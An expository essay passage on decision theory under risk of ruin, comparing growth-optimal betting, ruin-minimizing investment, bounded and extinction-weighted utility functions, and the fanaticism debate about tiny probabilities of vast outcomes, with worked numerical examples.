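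The agents' stakes could also come from following the growth rule with different beliefs about the odds. A gambler following that rule would stake 38.5%, the same as the square-root agent, if she believed that the bet wins 69% of the time, and 10.1%, the same as the agent with utility −1/x, if she believed that it wins 55% of the time. Robson, Samuelson and Steiner, in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, had earlier found an equivalence between expected utility and what they call "wishful thinking". They used the theory of large deviations, which describes how fast the probability of an unusual average falls as the number of rounds grows. So an agent who bets cautiously in repeated bets may have a strongly curved utility function, or she may want the fastest growth and be pessimistic about her chances.

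Each utility function in the table has a single degree of curvature, which applies at both very low and very high wealth. An agent who fears poverty more than the logarithmic agent must therefore also care less about great riches. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner consider "two-tailed" utilities, which separate the fear of ruin from the hope of great wealth. One example is √x − 1/x. The first term dominates when wealth is large, making the agent eager for more, and the second dominates when wealth is close to zero, making her very cautious.

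Suppose an agent with this utility function must choose one share of her wealth to stake on the 60% bet in every round of a very long series. The square-root term alone favors a stake of 38.5%. But at that stake the average of 1/x grows by about 8% a round while the average of the square root grows by only 2%, so the 1/x penalty eventually outweighs the square-root term. The two averages grow at the same rate when she stakes about 26%, and her best fixed stake approaches that share as the series gets longer. Multiplying the penalty by 1,000 doesn't change this limit, because over enough rounds any difference in growth rates outweighs a constant factor. The limit does depend on how steeply her utility falls as wealth approaches zero. With a penalty of 1/x² instead of 1/x, she would have to stake less.

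## Minimizing the chance of ruin over a sequence of decisions

The growth rule limits a gambler's losses only because large losses slow her growth. A retiree who lives on savings may have a more direct aim, to make the money last until she dies. A natural rule for her is to choose the plan with the lowest probability of ever reaching ruin. This rule is one of the easiest to express as expected utility, even though it is stated without reference to utility and seems to put safety ahead of everything else.

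### A utility function for whole histories

The construction needs outcomes to be histories rather than fortunes, where a history is a complete record of what happens to the agent from her first decision to the end of her life. Every history in which she is never ruined gets a utility of 1, and every other history gets 0. The expected utility of a plan is then the probability that she avoids ruin, so ranking plans by expected utility is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest chance of ruin. Expected utility therefore fully represents this ranking, which satisfies all four axioms.

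A utility function for final wealth is not always enough to represent ruin aversion. Suppose the retiree counts herself as ruined if her savings ever fall below $10,000. She could die with $50,000 after never having less than $40,000, or after being penniless for three years. Anyone could reasonably prefer the first life, so John Broome's test allows the two lives to count as different outcomes.

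The rule also avoids maxipok's problem with continuity, but it has other drawbacks. Unlike a follower of maxipok, an agent who uses the 0-or-1 function is indifferent between the better state and the status quo, since neither involves ruin. She would live in poverty for 50 years to reduce her chance of ruin from one in a billion to one in two billion, and she considers ruin tomorrow no worse than ruin at 90.

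She also has no preference between plans that all lead to ruin eventually. This is a serious defect if the agent is a species with no natural end date. If the yearly risk of extinction stays constant forever, the probability of never going extinct is zero, whether that risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The rule therefore ranks the two risks equally, even though the species would survive 1,000 times as long on average under the smaller one. Using wealth or length of life to break ties would make the rule more sensible, but it would violate continuity again.

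### What a ruin-minimizing investor does

An agent who follows this rule still has to choose one step at a time, so she needs to know how good each possible fortune next year would be. The value of a fortune is her chance of avoiding ruin from that point on if she invests as well as possible. This chance works as a utility function for wealth, and we can calculate it from the opportunities she faces.

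Suppose a retiree spends $30,000 a year and has a 4% chance of dying in any year, whatever her age. She can lend or borrow at 3%, or invest in a fund that returns 8% on average with a volatility of 20%. With $1 million she could live on the interest, so her chance of ruin would be zero. For smaller savings, *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin under Ambiguity Aversion* (Bayraktar and Zhang, 2014) gives Virginia Young's earlier formulas for the lowest possible chance of ruin and the investment that achieves it. The table applies these formulas, with ruin defined as savings reaching zero.

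| Savings | Chance of ruin without the fund | Lowest chance of ruin | Amount to hold in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 68% | 43% | $489,000 |
| $500,000 | 40% | 13% | $326,000 |
| $750,000 | 16% | 1.8% | $163,000 |

Holding only safe assets is the riskier plan for her, because her spending would steadily use up her savings. Under the formula, she should also hold more of the fund as she gets poorer. With $250,000, she would borrow almost as much again and put everything in the fund. The model ignores that a bank would be unlikely to lend to her on those terms.

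Her chance of avoiding ruin is nevertheless a concave function of her savings, so she would refuse a small fair bet. She accepts the fund because it is favorable. The concavity comes from the arithmetic of running out of money, and it would change if the interest rate or her life expectancy did.

Bayraktar and Zhang point out that such an investor can avoid ruin by dying before her money runs out. They also consider an investor who doubts her estimate of the fund's average return and guards against less favorable ones, with a penalty for estimates far from her own. If her doubt is unlimited, she does not invest in the fund and avoids ruin only if she dies before her money runs out. Because this investor does not have a fixed probability for each history, the 0-or-1 function alone no longer represents her choices.

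### When a ruin minimizer invests like a consumer

Most economists who study investment assume that people seek utility from their rate of spending rather than survival. Bayraktar and Young (2006), in *Correspondence between Lifetime Minimum Wealth and Utility of Consumption*, asked when these two aims lead to the same investments. Both of their investors face a constant chance of death and can hold a safe asset with a fixed interest rate and a risky asset whose price follows a random walk in percentage terms, with a fixed average return and volatility.

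A fixed rule sets the first investor's spending at each level of wealth, so she chooses only how to invest. She wants to minimize the expected value of a penalty that depends on the lowest level her wealth reaches during her life. If the penalty is 1 when her wealth ever falls to a ruin level and 0 otherwise, she minimizes the probability of ruin. The penalty may instead grow with the size of the shortfall.

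Bayraktar and Young found that her best investments are the same for every penalty of this kind. Wealth in the model moves without jumps, so it must fall to $50,000 before it can fall to $10,000. The chance of falling to $10,000 is therefore the chance of falling to $50,000 multiplied by the chance of falling from there to $10,000. While she has more than $50,000, the investments that minimize her chance of falling to $50,000 also minimize her chance of falling to $10,000.

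The second investor chooses her spending and investments to maximize the expected utility of her consumption over her lifetime, with future utility discounted at a rate ρ. Suppose the two investors spend the same amount at every level of wealth in some range. Bayraktar and Young proved that they can invest alike throughout that range only if spending rises linearly with wealth, by ρ dollars for each extra dollar.

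The central step of the proof is short. Let h(w) be the first investor's lowest chance of ruin at wealth w, up to a constant factor, and let V(w) be the second investor's best expected utility. What each investor holds in the risky asset depends on the ratio of the first and second derivatives of her function, so if they invest alike, h′ is a constant multiple of V′, say kV′. Combining the equations for their best choices gives

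λh = k[(ρ + λ)V − u(c)]

where λ is the yearly chance of death and u(c) is the utility of spending at rate c. Taking the derivative with respect to wealth gives λh′ = k[(ρ + λ)V′ − u′(c)c′]. The second investor spends until an extra dollar of spending is worth as much to her as an extra dollar of savings, so u′(c) = V′. Every term now contains kV′, and canceling it leaves λ = ρ + λ − c′, so c′ = ρ.

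The second investor's utility function must also have *hyperbolic absolute risk aversion*, or HARA. Absolute risk aversion is −u″(c)/u′(c), which measures how strongly a person dislikes a small gamble of a fixed size at consumption c. In the HARA family, it equals 1 divided by a linear function of c. A familiar case is power utility, such as −1/c, where absolute risk aversion is inversely proportional to consumption. With this utility, the investor puts the same share of her wealth in the risky asset whether she is rich or poor. Bayraktar and Young also proved the converse, that a HARA investor of the right kind invests like the ruin minimizer if they spend alike.

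The retiree who spends $30,000 a year whatever her savings has no such counterpart, because the second investor always spends more when she is richer. Suppose instead that the retiree spends 5% of her savings each year. Her savings then never reach zero, so ruin has to mean falling to some positive level. To minimize her chance of ruin in the same market, she puts 30% of her wealth in the fund, the same share as an investor with power utility and a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 4.2.

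We can test whether this coefficient describes a taste by changing her life expectancy. If her yearly chance of death rises from 4% to 8%, the ruin minimizer reduces her share in the fund to 20%, which corresponds to a coefficient of 6.3. An investor with a fixed power utility would keep 30% in the fund. Bayraktar and Young also note that their result fails if the interest rate and the discount rate vary over time. The theorem therefore supports the reduction only in a weak sense, because a single utility function for consumption reproduces all the choices over a range of wealth in one market but may not do so in another.

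Bayraktar and Young see the correspondence as support for minimizing ruin, because in some cases minimizing ruin agrees with an established theory. In other cases, they think it is the better explanation. If ρ is below the interest rate, the matching utility function implies that people should put less money at risk as they get richer. Economists usually find this implausible as a preference, but it is a sensible policy for someone who is approaching enough wealth to be safe for life.

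### The chance of missing a target

Some investors worry less about bankruptcy than about falling behind a target. Stutzer (2003), in *Portfolio choice with endogenous utility*, considers an investor who wants to minimize the probability that her wealth grows no faster than a target rate she has chosen. He uses large deviations theory to show that, over a long horizon, minimizing this probability is equivalent to maximizing a power utility of wealth measured relative to the target.

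For any positive number θ, the quantity (wealth/target)^(−θ) is at least 1 whenever an investor misses her target, so its average is at least as large as her probability of missing. She minimizes this upper bound by maximizing the expected value of −(wealth/target)^(−θ), which is a power utility with a relative risk aversion of 1 + θ. Over many rounds, choosing the best θ together with the best investment makes the probability of missing decline as fast as possible.

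Suppose a gambler repeatedly makes an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, and her target is growth of 1% a round. Her best stake is 14.1% of her wealth, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1.43. After 1,000 rounds she has about a 3% chance of missing her target, compared with about 6% if she staked 20%, as the growth rule recommends. However, her median wealth would be about a sixth of what it would be under the growth rule.

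If the chance of winning rises to 65%, an investor with a fixed risk-aversion coefficient of 1.43 will raise her stake to 21.4%. The gambler who fears missing her target keeps her stake at 14.1%, so an observer would now infer that her coefficient is 2.18. Stutzer concludes more generally that the coefficient depends on the available investments, whereas standard models treat it as independent of them.

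In *On Growth-Optimality vs. Security Against Underperformance*, Stutzer (2011) counts the theory's lack of an adjustable coefficient as an advantage, because a theory with fewer unobservable parameters is easier to refute. But the investor still has to choose a target, and the theory doesn't determine how ambitious it should be. That choice now reflects part of what economists call her taste for risk. *Disparity, Shortfall, and Twice-Endogenous HARA Utility* (Haley, McGee and Walker, 2013) extended the approach from power utility to the whole HARA family.

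Over a fixed number of rounds, minimizing the chance of missing a target is the same as maximizing expected utility, with a utility of 1 for hitting the target and 0 for missing it. Puhalskii and Stutzer (2016), in *On minimizing a portfolio's shortfall probability*, avoid a fixed horizon because many investors don't have one, and investors in the same mutual fund may have different horizons. They rank portfolios by how fast the probability of falling short of a benchmark declines over time. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, describe Stutzer's criterion as a non-expected-utility criterion that is equivalent to expected utility only in the long run.

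Ranking plans by how fast the probability of missing the target falls violates two axioms of expected utility, independence and continuity. Suppose that this probability falls by 3% a round under plan A, 2% under plan B and 1% under plan C, so the investor prefers A to B. If a coin toss will give her either A or C, then after many rounds nearly all of the chance of missing comes from C, so the probability falls by 1% a round. The same is true of a coin toss between B and C. She is therefore indifferent between the two tosses, but independence requires her to prefer the first. Continuity fails because even a one-in-a-million chance of C makes a mixture of A and C decline at C's rate, so no such mixture is exactly as good as B. The equivalence with power utility holds for choices between investments in a given market, but not for lotteries over plans.

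### Caution that comes from lost earnings

In all these cases, the agent dislikes ruin or shortfall for its own sake. An agent can also avoid ruin only because it would end her future earnings, even if every unit of reward is worth the same to her.

Suppose she has ten future periods ahead of her, each worth 1. She can take a gamble now that pays a gain G with a 90% chance and ruins her with a 10% chance. If she declines, she keeps the 10. If she accepts, she has a 90% chance of 10 + G and otherwise gets nothing. She should therefore accept only if

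0.9 × (10 + G) > 10

which requires a gain above 1.11. An observer who looked only at the gamble might expect her to accept any positive gain, since she does not pay anything today if she loses. With 100 future periods instead of ten, she would need more than 11.1.

The measurement method from the first section gives the right answer here if we interpret it correctly. For a gain of 1, she will accept any chance of ruin up to 1 in 11. If the status quo has utility 0 and the gain has utility 1, ruin therefore has utility −10, which matches the value of the ten periods she would lose.

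Another agent might attach a cost of 10 to ruin itself, however much of her life remains. The two agents make the same choices when they have ten periods left. With only one period left, the first accepts the gamble for any gain above 0.11, but the second still requires more than 1.11. We can therefore sometimes find out why an agent avoids ruin by changing how many periods she has left.

The same mechanism can make wealth look as if it had concave utility. Suppose that in each of ten periods an agent has a 10% chance of an accident that costs her one unit of wealth, and she earns 1 in every period that ends before her wealth has run out. The first unit of starting wealth adds 5.86 to her expected earnings, the second adds 3.03 and the third only 0.90. The third unit adds so little because it helps her only if she has at least two accidents, which has a probability of about 26%.

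With two units, she would refuse to bet one of them on a fair coin toss, because the bet would lower her expected earnings to 7.82. Economists call the function from her current position to her best expected future reward her *value function*. Hers is concave near ruin, even though she cares only about expected earnings.

In this case the reduction succeeds even in the strongest sense. One utility function over histories, the agent's total earnings, reproduces all her choices and describes her reason for making them. But this doesn't help someone who thinks ruin deserves more weight than the earnings lost to it, because the agent will accept any chance of ruin short of certainty if the gain is large enough.

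### Caution and gambling near a catastrophe

However, a value function need not be concave near ruin. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied an agent who moves along a line and whose game ends if she reaches zero. At each step she chooses between a safe action, which moves her a fixed amount, and a risky one, which moves her up with some probability and otherwise down. Her reward is the distance she moves, she discounts future rewards, and reaching zero can carry an extra penalty. Chen calculated the best policy for 495 settings of the model.

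In one setting, the safe action always gains 1, and the risky action gains 24 with a 65% chance and otherwise loses 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, yet the best policy is to take the safe action in the 30 positions nearest zero, where a single loss would end the game, and the risky action beyond them.

Inside the safe zone, her value function is convex. She discounts each period by 5%, so each step toward the zone where she would take the risky action is worth more than the last. At position 15, she would accept a one-time fair bet of five positions, because it could not ruin her. Her caution about the risky action comes from the sudden loss at zero, not from concavity.

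The behavior reverses when both actions lose on average. In Chen's example, the safe action loses 16, and the risky action gains 30 with a 40% chance and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. Ruin is certain in the end, so she can only postpone it. The best policy is to take the risky action in the 16 positions nearest zero, because the safe action would cause immediate ruin there and the risky one offers a 40% chance of delay. In all 69 settings of this kind, the best policy was to take the risky action in the positions nearest zero.

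Chen compares this reversal with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. They found that people tend to avoid risks when they expect gains, seek risks when they expect losses, and weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. In the first example above, when the agent is far from zero, a loss lowers future value by about 2.23 times as much as a win raises it. Chen derives a formula for this ratio from the odds, the discount rate and the relative sizes of the win and the loss. Even when the win and the loss are the same size, a 65% chance of winning and a discount factor of 0.95 give a ratio of 2.14.

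The closeness to 2.25 means less than it may appear to. Far from zero, the fall and the rise in future value both shrink almost to nothing, so their ratio hardly affects the agent's choices, and she always takes the risky action. The ratio also varies with the chance of winning, from 1.55 at 55% to 4.34 at 80%. Chen does not claim to explain human loss aversion, and says the model leaves out framing and distorted probabilities, which are central to prospect theory.

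The policies seem fairly robust within the model. A program that learned by trial and error over 500,000 games, without being given the odds, arrived at nearly the same values as the exact calculation. Adding random noise to the movements, up to half the size of a loss, changed the ratio by less than 10%. But the model has only one dimension, two actions and one catastrophe, and Chen leaves more complicated settings to future work.

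It is also unclear how much of the caution comes from lost earnings alone. Chen's agent receives a penalty of 100 for catastrophe in the first example and 100,000 in the second, which resembles assigning ruin a very low utility. Changing the penalty did not affect the ratio far from zero, but the penalty still factors into every choice that risks immediate ruin.

Chen's agent maximizes the expected value of her discounted rewards and any penalty, so she can be fully represented as an expected-utility maximizer. This requires treating whole histories as outcomes. An observer who tried to give her a utility function over her position alone would infer that, near zero, she is risk-averse when the risky action gains on average and risk-seeking when both actions lose, although her aims are the same in both settings.

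## Concave, bounded and extinction-weighted utility compared

An investor who fears ruin can usually stake less, but when the stake is the whole world, she may only be able to accept or refuse. The economist Tyler Cowen described such a gamble in a 2022 interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler). Bankman-Fried, a utilitarian, had just said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

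Bankman-Fried's one real reservation was that the two Earths must not interact. Otherwise, humanity might have settled the second one anyway, and adding it would not double the value. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead. His arithmetic is right. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02. After ten rounds, the chance that anything survives is about 1 in 840, but whatever survives is worth 1,024 Earths, so the expected value is 1.22 Earths.

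### The doubling gamble under different utility functions

Let x be the value of the world now, with a value of 0 for ruin, and let p be the chance of doubling it. An agent with utility function u accepts when

p × u(2x) + (1 − p) × u(ruin) > u(x)

which we can rearrange as

p > [u(x) − u(ruin)] / [u(2x) − u(ruin)]

The right-hand side is the utility gap between ruin and her current world, divided by the gap between ruin and the doubled world. If her utility is x, this ratio is one half, so she accepts the gamble whenever the chance of doubling is above 50%.

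Suppose instead that her utility is x raised to a power a between 0 and 1, which makes it concave and gives ruin a utility of 0. She then accepts a double-or-nothing gamble only if the chance of winning is above 2^(−a), whatever the value of x. With a = 0.97 this threshold is 51.05%, so she refuses Cowen's 51% gamble. But she accepts a 52% chance in every round, and after 20 rounds the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 480,000. A square-root utility raises the threshold to 70.7%. To refuse every chance below 99.9%, she would need a power of about 0.0014, and a world 1,000 times as valuable as ours would then have a utility only 1% higher.

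The bounded function x/(1 + x), with a ceiling of 1, leads to different behavior because its threshold rises as the world improves. The threshold is

(1 + 2x)/(2 + 2x)

which is 75% when x is 1, 90% when x is 4 and 94.4% when x is 8. An agent who starts at 1 and can repeatedly take a 99.9% chance of doubling will accept nine times and stop at 512, with a 99.1% chance of getting that far. She can safely decide one round at a time. Since the threshold only rises, if one doubling is not worth the risk, neither are two in a row. The same holds for any utility function with a ceiling. As x grows, u(x) and u(2x) both approach the ceiling, their ratio approaches 1, and sooner or later she refuses any fixed chance below certainty.

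With logarithmic utility, ruin has a utility of minus infinity, so the agent refuses the gamble whenever the probability p of avoiding ruin is below 1. In *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility*, Lynn describes this attitude as double-or-half instead of double-or-nothing. For an even chance of doubling the world's value, the agent would risk at most halving it.

A concave utility function makes an agent risk-averse only about the quantity it applies to. Economists usually apply it to consumption in each period and then add up the periods' utilities. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, point out that this traditional model assumes risk neutrality about the total, and compare it with a multiplicative model that is risk-averse about the total, in an economy that may collapse. If we ignore discounting and each century of civilization adds a utility of 1, an agent who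 adds up centuries is indifferent between 100 centuries for certain and an even chance of 200 or none, however concave her utility for consumption within a century. If she instead maximizes the expected value of 1 − exp(−T/100), where T is the number of centuries, she needs about a 73% chance of 200 centuries to give up the certain 100. That function is multiplicative because exp(−T/100) is a product with one factor for each century.

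### What sets the accepted risk of ruin

It's tempting to conclude that a ceiling on utility makes an agent strongly averse to ruin. Her refusals in the later rounds do not establish this, because the prize was only ever a doubling. If we let the prize be as large as we like, the highest chance of ruin she will accept approaches

[ceiling − u(x)] / [ceiling − u(ruin)]

If ruin has value 0 and the present world has value 1, an expected-utility maximizer with the bounded utility function x/(1 + x) will reject any gamble with a 50% or greater chance of ruin, however valuable the alternative. She will accept a 40% chance of ruin if the alternative is a world more than five times as valuable as the present one, and a 49% chance if it is more than 50 times as valuable.

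The chance of ruin she accepts therefore depends on how much of the distance from ruin to the ceiling still lies above her. We can vary this with the utility function x/(b + x), where b is the value at which the world is halfway to the ceiling. At x = 1, the highest chance of ruin she accepts is b/(1 + b) for an unlimited prize and half of that for a doubling. If b is a million, so that the future could be enormously better than the present, she would accept almost any chance of ruin for a large enough prize and nearly 50% for a doubling. If b is 0.001, she accepts at most 1 in 1,001, but the present world then already has 99.9% of the utility that any world could have.

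Any expected-utility maximizer with a 1 in 1,000 limit on the risk of ruin must place the present 99.9% of the way from ruin to the utility ceiling. One way to do this is to bend the whole curve, but that also makes her more cautious about losses far short of ruin. When b = 1, she accepts a double-or-half gamble at anything better than even odds, but when b = 0.001, she wants a 2 in 3 chance of doubling.

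An extinction weight avoids this side effect. She keeps x/(1 + x) for every world that survives and gives ruin a utility of its own, low enough to produce the limit she wants. For a highest acceptable chance r, the formula is

u(ruin) = ceiling − [ceiling − u(x)]/r

If she accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin at x = 1, however large the prize, then the utility of ruin is 1 − 0.5/0.001 = −499. This extends the −(1 − p)/p measurement from a single better state to all possible prizes. To double x, she now accepts at most about a 1 in 3,000 chance of ruin, and her choices among surviving worlds do not change.

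| Utility of a world worth x | Utility of ruin | Chance of doubling needed at x = 1 | Chance needed at x = 8 | Highest chance of ruin for any prize, at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 50% | 50% | anything short of certainty |
| x^0.97 | 0 | 51.05% | 51.05% | anything short of certainty |
| x/(1 + x) | 0 | 75% | 94.4% | just under 50% |
| x/(1 + x) | −499 | 99.97% | 99.99% | just under 0.1% |
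| ln x | minus infinity | none is enough | none is enough | zero |

An extinction penalty reliably prevents ruinous bets only if the utility of surviving worlds is also bounded. Suppose an agent assigns utility x to surviving worlds and −1,000 to ruin. At x = 1 she refuses a bet with a 51% chance of doubling x and a 49% chance of ruin, but she would accept it once x exceeded 24,500, because the prize grows with x while the penalty stays fixed. She would also accept a package of 349 rounds at x = 1, since survival contributes 1.02^349, or about 1,003, to her expected utility, which just outweighs the penalty. Her chance of surviving all the rounds is about 1 in 10^102.

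An extinction weight also creates a large gap in utility between ruin and every other outcome, however bad. The agent who gives ruin −499 would rather accept a certain loss of 99.9% of the world's value than a 0.11% risk of extinction. Many people who fear extinction would balk at this trade. She can reply that x measures the value of the whole future, so a small band of survivors whose descendants rebuild civilization has a future worth far more than a thousandth of ours. This reply fails if the collapse is permanent, and she must then decide whether the survival of a last remnant of humanity matters that much.

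### When ruin is not the worst outcome

In all the cases so far, nothing was worse than ruin. But concavity penalizes the worst outcomes in a lottery, and these may be worse than extinction. Suppose that if humanity survives, its future has a 55% chance of being worth +100 and a 45% chance of being worth −100, because it contains more misery than happiness. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 55 − 45 = +10, so an agent who maximizes expected value wants humanity to continue.

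Now give her the concave utility −exp(−x/100). The good future has a utility of −0.37, extinction −1 and the bad future −2.72. Going on has an expected utility of

0.55 × (−0.37) + 0.45 × (−2.72) = −1.43

and she prefers extinction. To her, going on is as bad as a certain future worth −35, and she would need a chance of at least 73% of the good future to change her mind. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has reached a similar conclusion with a function that reweights probabilities in place of a concave utility.

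So being more risk-averse and being more averse to extinction can lead to opposite choices. An extinction weight will restore the preference for survival, but only if it puts extinction below −1.43. She must then hold that extinction is worse than a future worth −35, in which people exist and on balance suffer. She might believe this because she values things besides welfare, such as the continuation of human projects. But this is a claim about how bad extinction is, and it doesn't follow from any degree of risk aversion.

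Bounding utility from below doesn't help much either. If utility can't fall below some level, further harm must eventually make almost no difference to it, and the curve becomes convex. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the result negative timidity and find it especially implausible. An agent with such a function would accept a large added risk of much more suffering for a slightly better chance of escaping suffering altogether.

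### Tiny probabilities of vast prizes

An agent who rejects any upper bound on utility faces a different difficulty, which Beckstead and Thomas introduce with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

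If you would reject one of the trades however large the new prize, your view is *timid*, because a slight drop in probability outweighs any gain. If you accept them all, it is *reckless*, meaning you would give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of something big enough. The only other option is to deny that the last ticket is better than the first, even though each is better than the one before. For an expected-utility maximizer, being reckless is the same as having a utility function with no upper bound, since then for any sure outcome x and any probability p > 0, some prize y has u(y) > u(x)/p, taking the baseline as 0.

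Concavity alone does not stop an agent from staking the world on a tiny chance of a large enough prize. The agent with utility x^0.97, who refuses Cowen's gamble, would stake it on a one in a trillion chance of a world more than 2.35 trillion times as valuable. With square-root utility, the prize would have to be more than 10^24 times as valuable. Even an agent with logarithmic utility will take extreme risks short of ruin. She would accept a 99.9% chance of losing 99% of the world's value if the remaining 0.1% chance multiplied its value by more than 10^1998.

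The St. Petersburg lottery returns in the same way. As Lynn recounts, Karl Menger observed in the 1930s that Bernoulli's logarithm only moves the infinite expectation to another lottery, because the prizes can be set in units of utility. For an agent with square-root utility, prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on, at probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each add 1 to her expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas stress how odd it is that such a lottery is better than each of its possible results, so whatever she wins, she would rather have a fresh ticket. They prove that any reckless theory, including those that reject expected utility, must either accept lotteries of this kind or deny that one lottery is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

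The doubling gamble itself has this defect when the number of rounds is unlimited. With a 52% chance of doubling, each further round raises the expected utility of an agent with utility x^0.97 by 1.9%. She therefore has no best plan, because any plan to stop after a fixed number of rounds is improved by adding one more, and never stopping makes ruin certain, which is worse than not playing.

Infinite prizes make matters worse. If she prefers a tiny chance of a large finite prize to a sure good, she must also prefer the same chance of an infinite prize, so any chance of an infinite payoff outranks every finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession, and it violates continuity. Bankman-Fried conceded a similar problem when Cowen asked whether any implications of utilitarianism seemed wrong to him. He named infinite utility as the area where the mathematics breaks down, and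 said that it matters.

Defenders of unbounded utility can say that our intuitions about such numbers are poor evidence. People find it hard to grasp the difference between a billion and a trillion lives, and anyone offered a one in 10^21 chance in real life should suspect a trick. Defenders can also say that the case for no ceiling is strong wherever value adds up, since a millionth life saved seems to matter as much as the first. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) quotes an example from Bostrom that follows from this. Because space settlement could support so many people, reducing existential risk by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. An agent without a ceiling may therefore stake the world on a favorable gamble and make immense sacrifices to remove a negligible danger to it.

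### What a ceiling costs

The timid agent also faces difficulties, some of them at ordinary probabilities. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life would bring her almost to her utility ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings 10^10 happy years and tails an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10^80 happy years and tails an hour and one second of misery. She must prefer the first, because the extra happy years add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away.

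A ceiling on utility also doesn't stop an agent from favoring long shots. In another of their examples, the citizens of a utopia believe on good evidence that their ancestors lived equally well, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the evidence is right, the world's value is already near the ceiling and nothing the citizens do adds much, but if the past was terrible, their actions could add much more. It may therefore be better for them to help a few people in the unlikely event that there was a conspiracy than to help everyone in the likely event that there wasn't.

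The most discussed objection is that the value of our actions then depends on what exists elsewhere. If the agent in the doubling gamble has utility x/(1 + x), and there is also a distant civilization worth B Earths that the gamble cannot affect, she accepts when p exceeds (3 + B)/(4 + 2B). With B at 0, she needs 75%. With B above 48, she accepts at 51%, so she would take Cowen's gamble with the Earth only because the distant civilization exists.

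The value of saving or creating lives changes in the same way. Suppose her utility is x/(1 + x), where x is the number of lives, and a coin toss determines whether a distant galaxy contains 1,001 lives (heads) or none (tails). She can either create any number of lives here if the coin lands heads, or have a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating 1,001 lives here if it lands tails. She prefers the second option, even if the first would create a trillion lives and is 1,000 times as likely to succeed. If she knew the galaxy was empty however the coin landed, she would prefer the first.

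Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, counts this among several severe drawbacks of refusing tiny chances of vast value. Another is that a non-fanatic may not rank lotteries the way she already knows she would if she learned more. Wilkinson's example is the ancient Indus Valley, about whose inhabitants we know little. It seems absurd that uncertainty about how well they lived can lead a non-fanatic to judge a risky option better than a safe one, even though she would withdraw that judgment whatever archaeologists discovered.

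Russell has a strong reply to both objections. If distant events never matter, then adding the same distant lottery to each of two lotteries can't change their ranking. Let W be a St. Petersburg lottery that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, and let X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in every outcome. W is plainly better than X and better than Y. But with one extra coin flip, we can arrange X and Y so that their total always equals that of two copies of W. If W nearby is better than X nearby, and W far away is better than Y far away, then two copies of W are better than X and Y together, even though the totals are always the same. Anyone who accepts that W is better than X must therefore either accept that distant events sometimes matter or deny that only the total number of lives counts.

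The reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. A restricted rule, which ignores distant lotteries only when all the lotteries have finitely many outcomes, avoids the contradiction and still leads to fanaticism. Russell doubts that anything supports the restricted rule except the intuition behind the unrestricted rule, which is false. On the Indus Valley argument, he shows that Wilkinson's principle about what we would conclude after learning more is inconsistent with fanaticism, given the uncontroversial assumption that better chances of better outcomes are better. Fanaticism implies that some lotteries are better than each of their possible outcomes, which directly violates the principle.

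The agent with bounded utility can even keep distant events from affecting her choices at all, by giving nearby and faraway value separate ceilings and adding the two. But then no improvement in another galaxy, however large, could make up for a sufficiently large loss in this one. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2023) replies to Russell that a version of the argument from unaffected events survives his criticism, and *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson 2024) continues the debate. Russell declines to choose, and says that every consistent view is strange.

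### Unbounded harms and the dismal theorem

One of Russell's models assigns utility −2^(−n) to a world containing n happy lives. Adding the same known number of distant lives to every outcome then multiplies all the expected utilities by the same positive factor, so no choice changes. The function −exp(−x/100) has the same property. It is also bounded above, so an agent who uses it isn't tempted by tiny chances of vast prizes.

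However, the function has no lower bound, so tiny chances of vast harms dominate her choices. Suppose that humanity's future has a one in a million chance of being worth −1,400 and will otherwise be as good as we like. The bad case alone contributes about −1.2 to expected utility, so she prefers extinction, at −1. Russell proves a more general result. Given some modest principles about risk, and the assumption that changes far away can always make up for changes nearby, anyone whose choices don't depend on known distant facts must let tiny probabilities of either vast goods or vast harms dominate.

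Economists met the same problem in climate policy. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts from the fact that we have limited data for learning how strongly the climate will respond to greenhouse gases and how variable the response is. Averaging over the possibilities produces a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which probabilities shrink slowly as results become more extreme. Combined with power utility, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, this leads to his "dismal theorem". McKitrick, in *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, states the theorem as the claim that people's willingness to pay for insurance against warming is effectively infinite.

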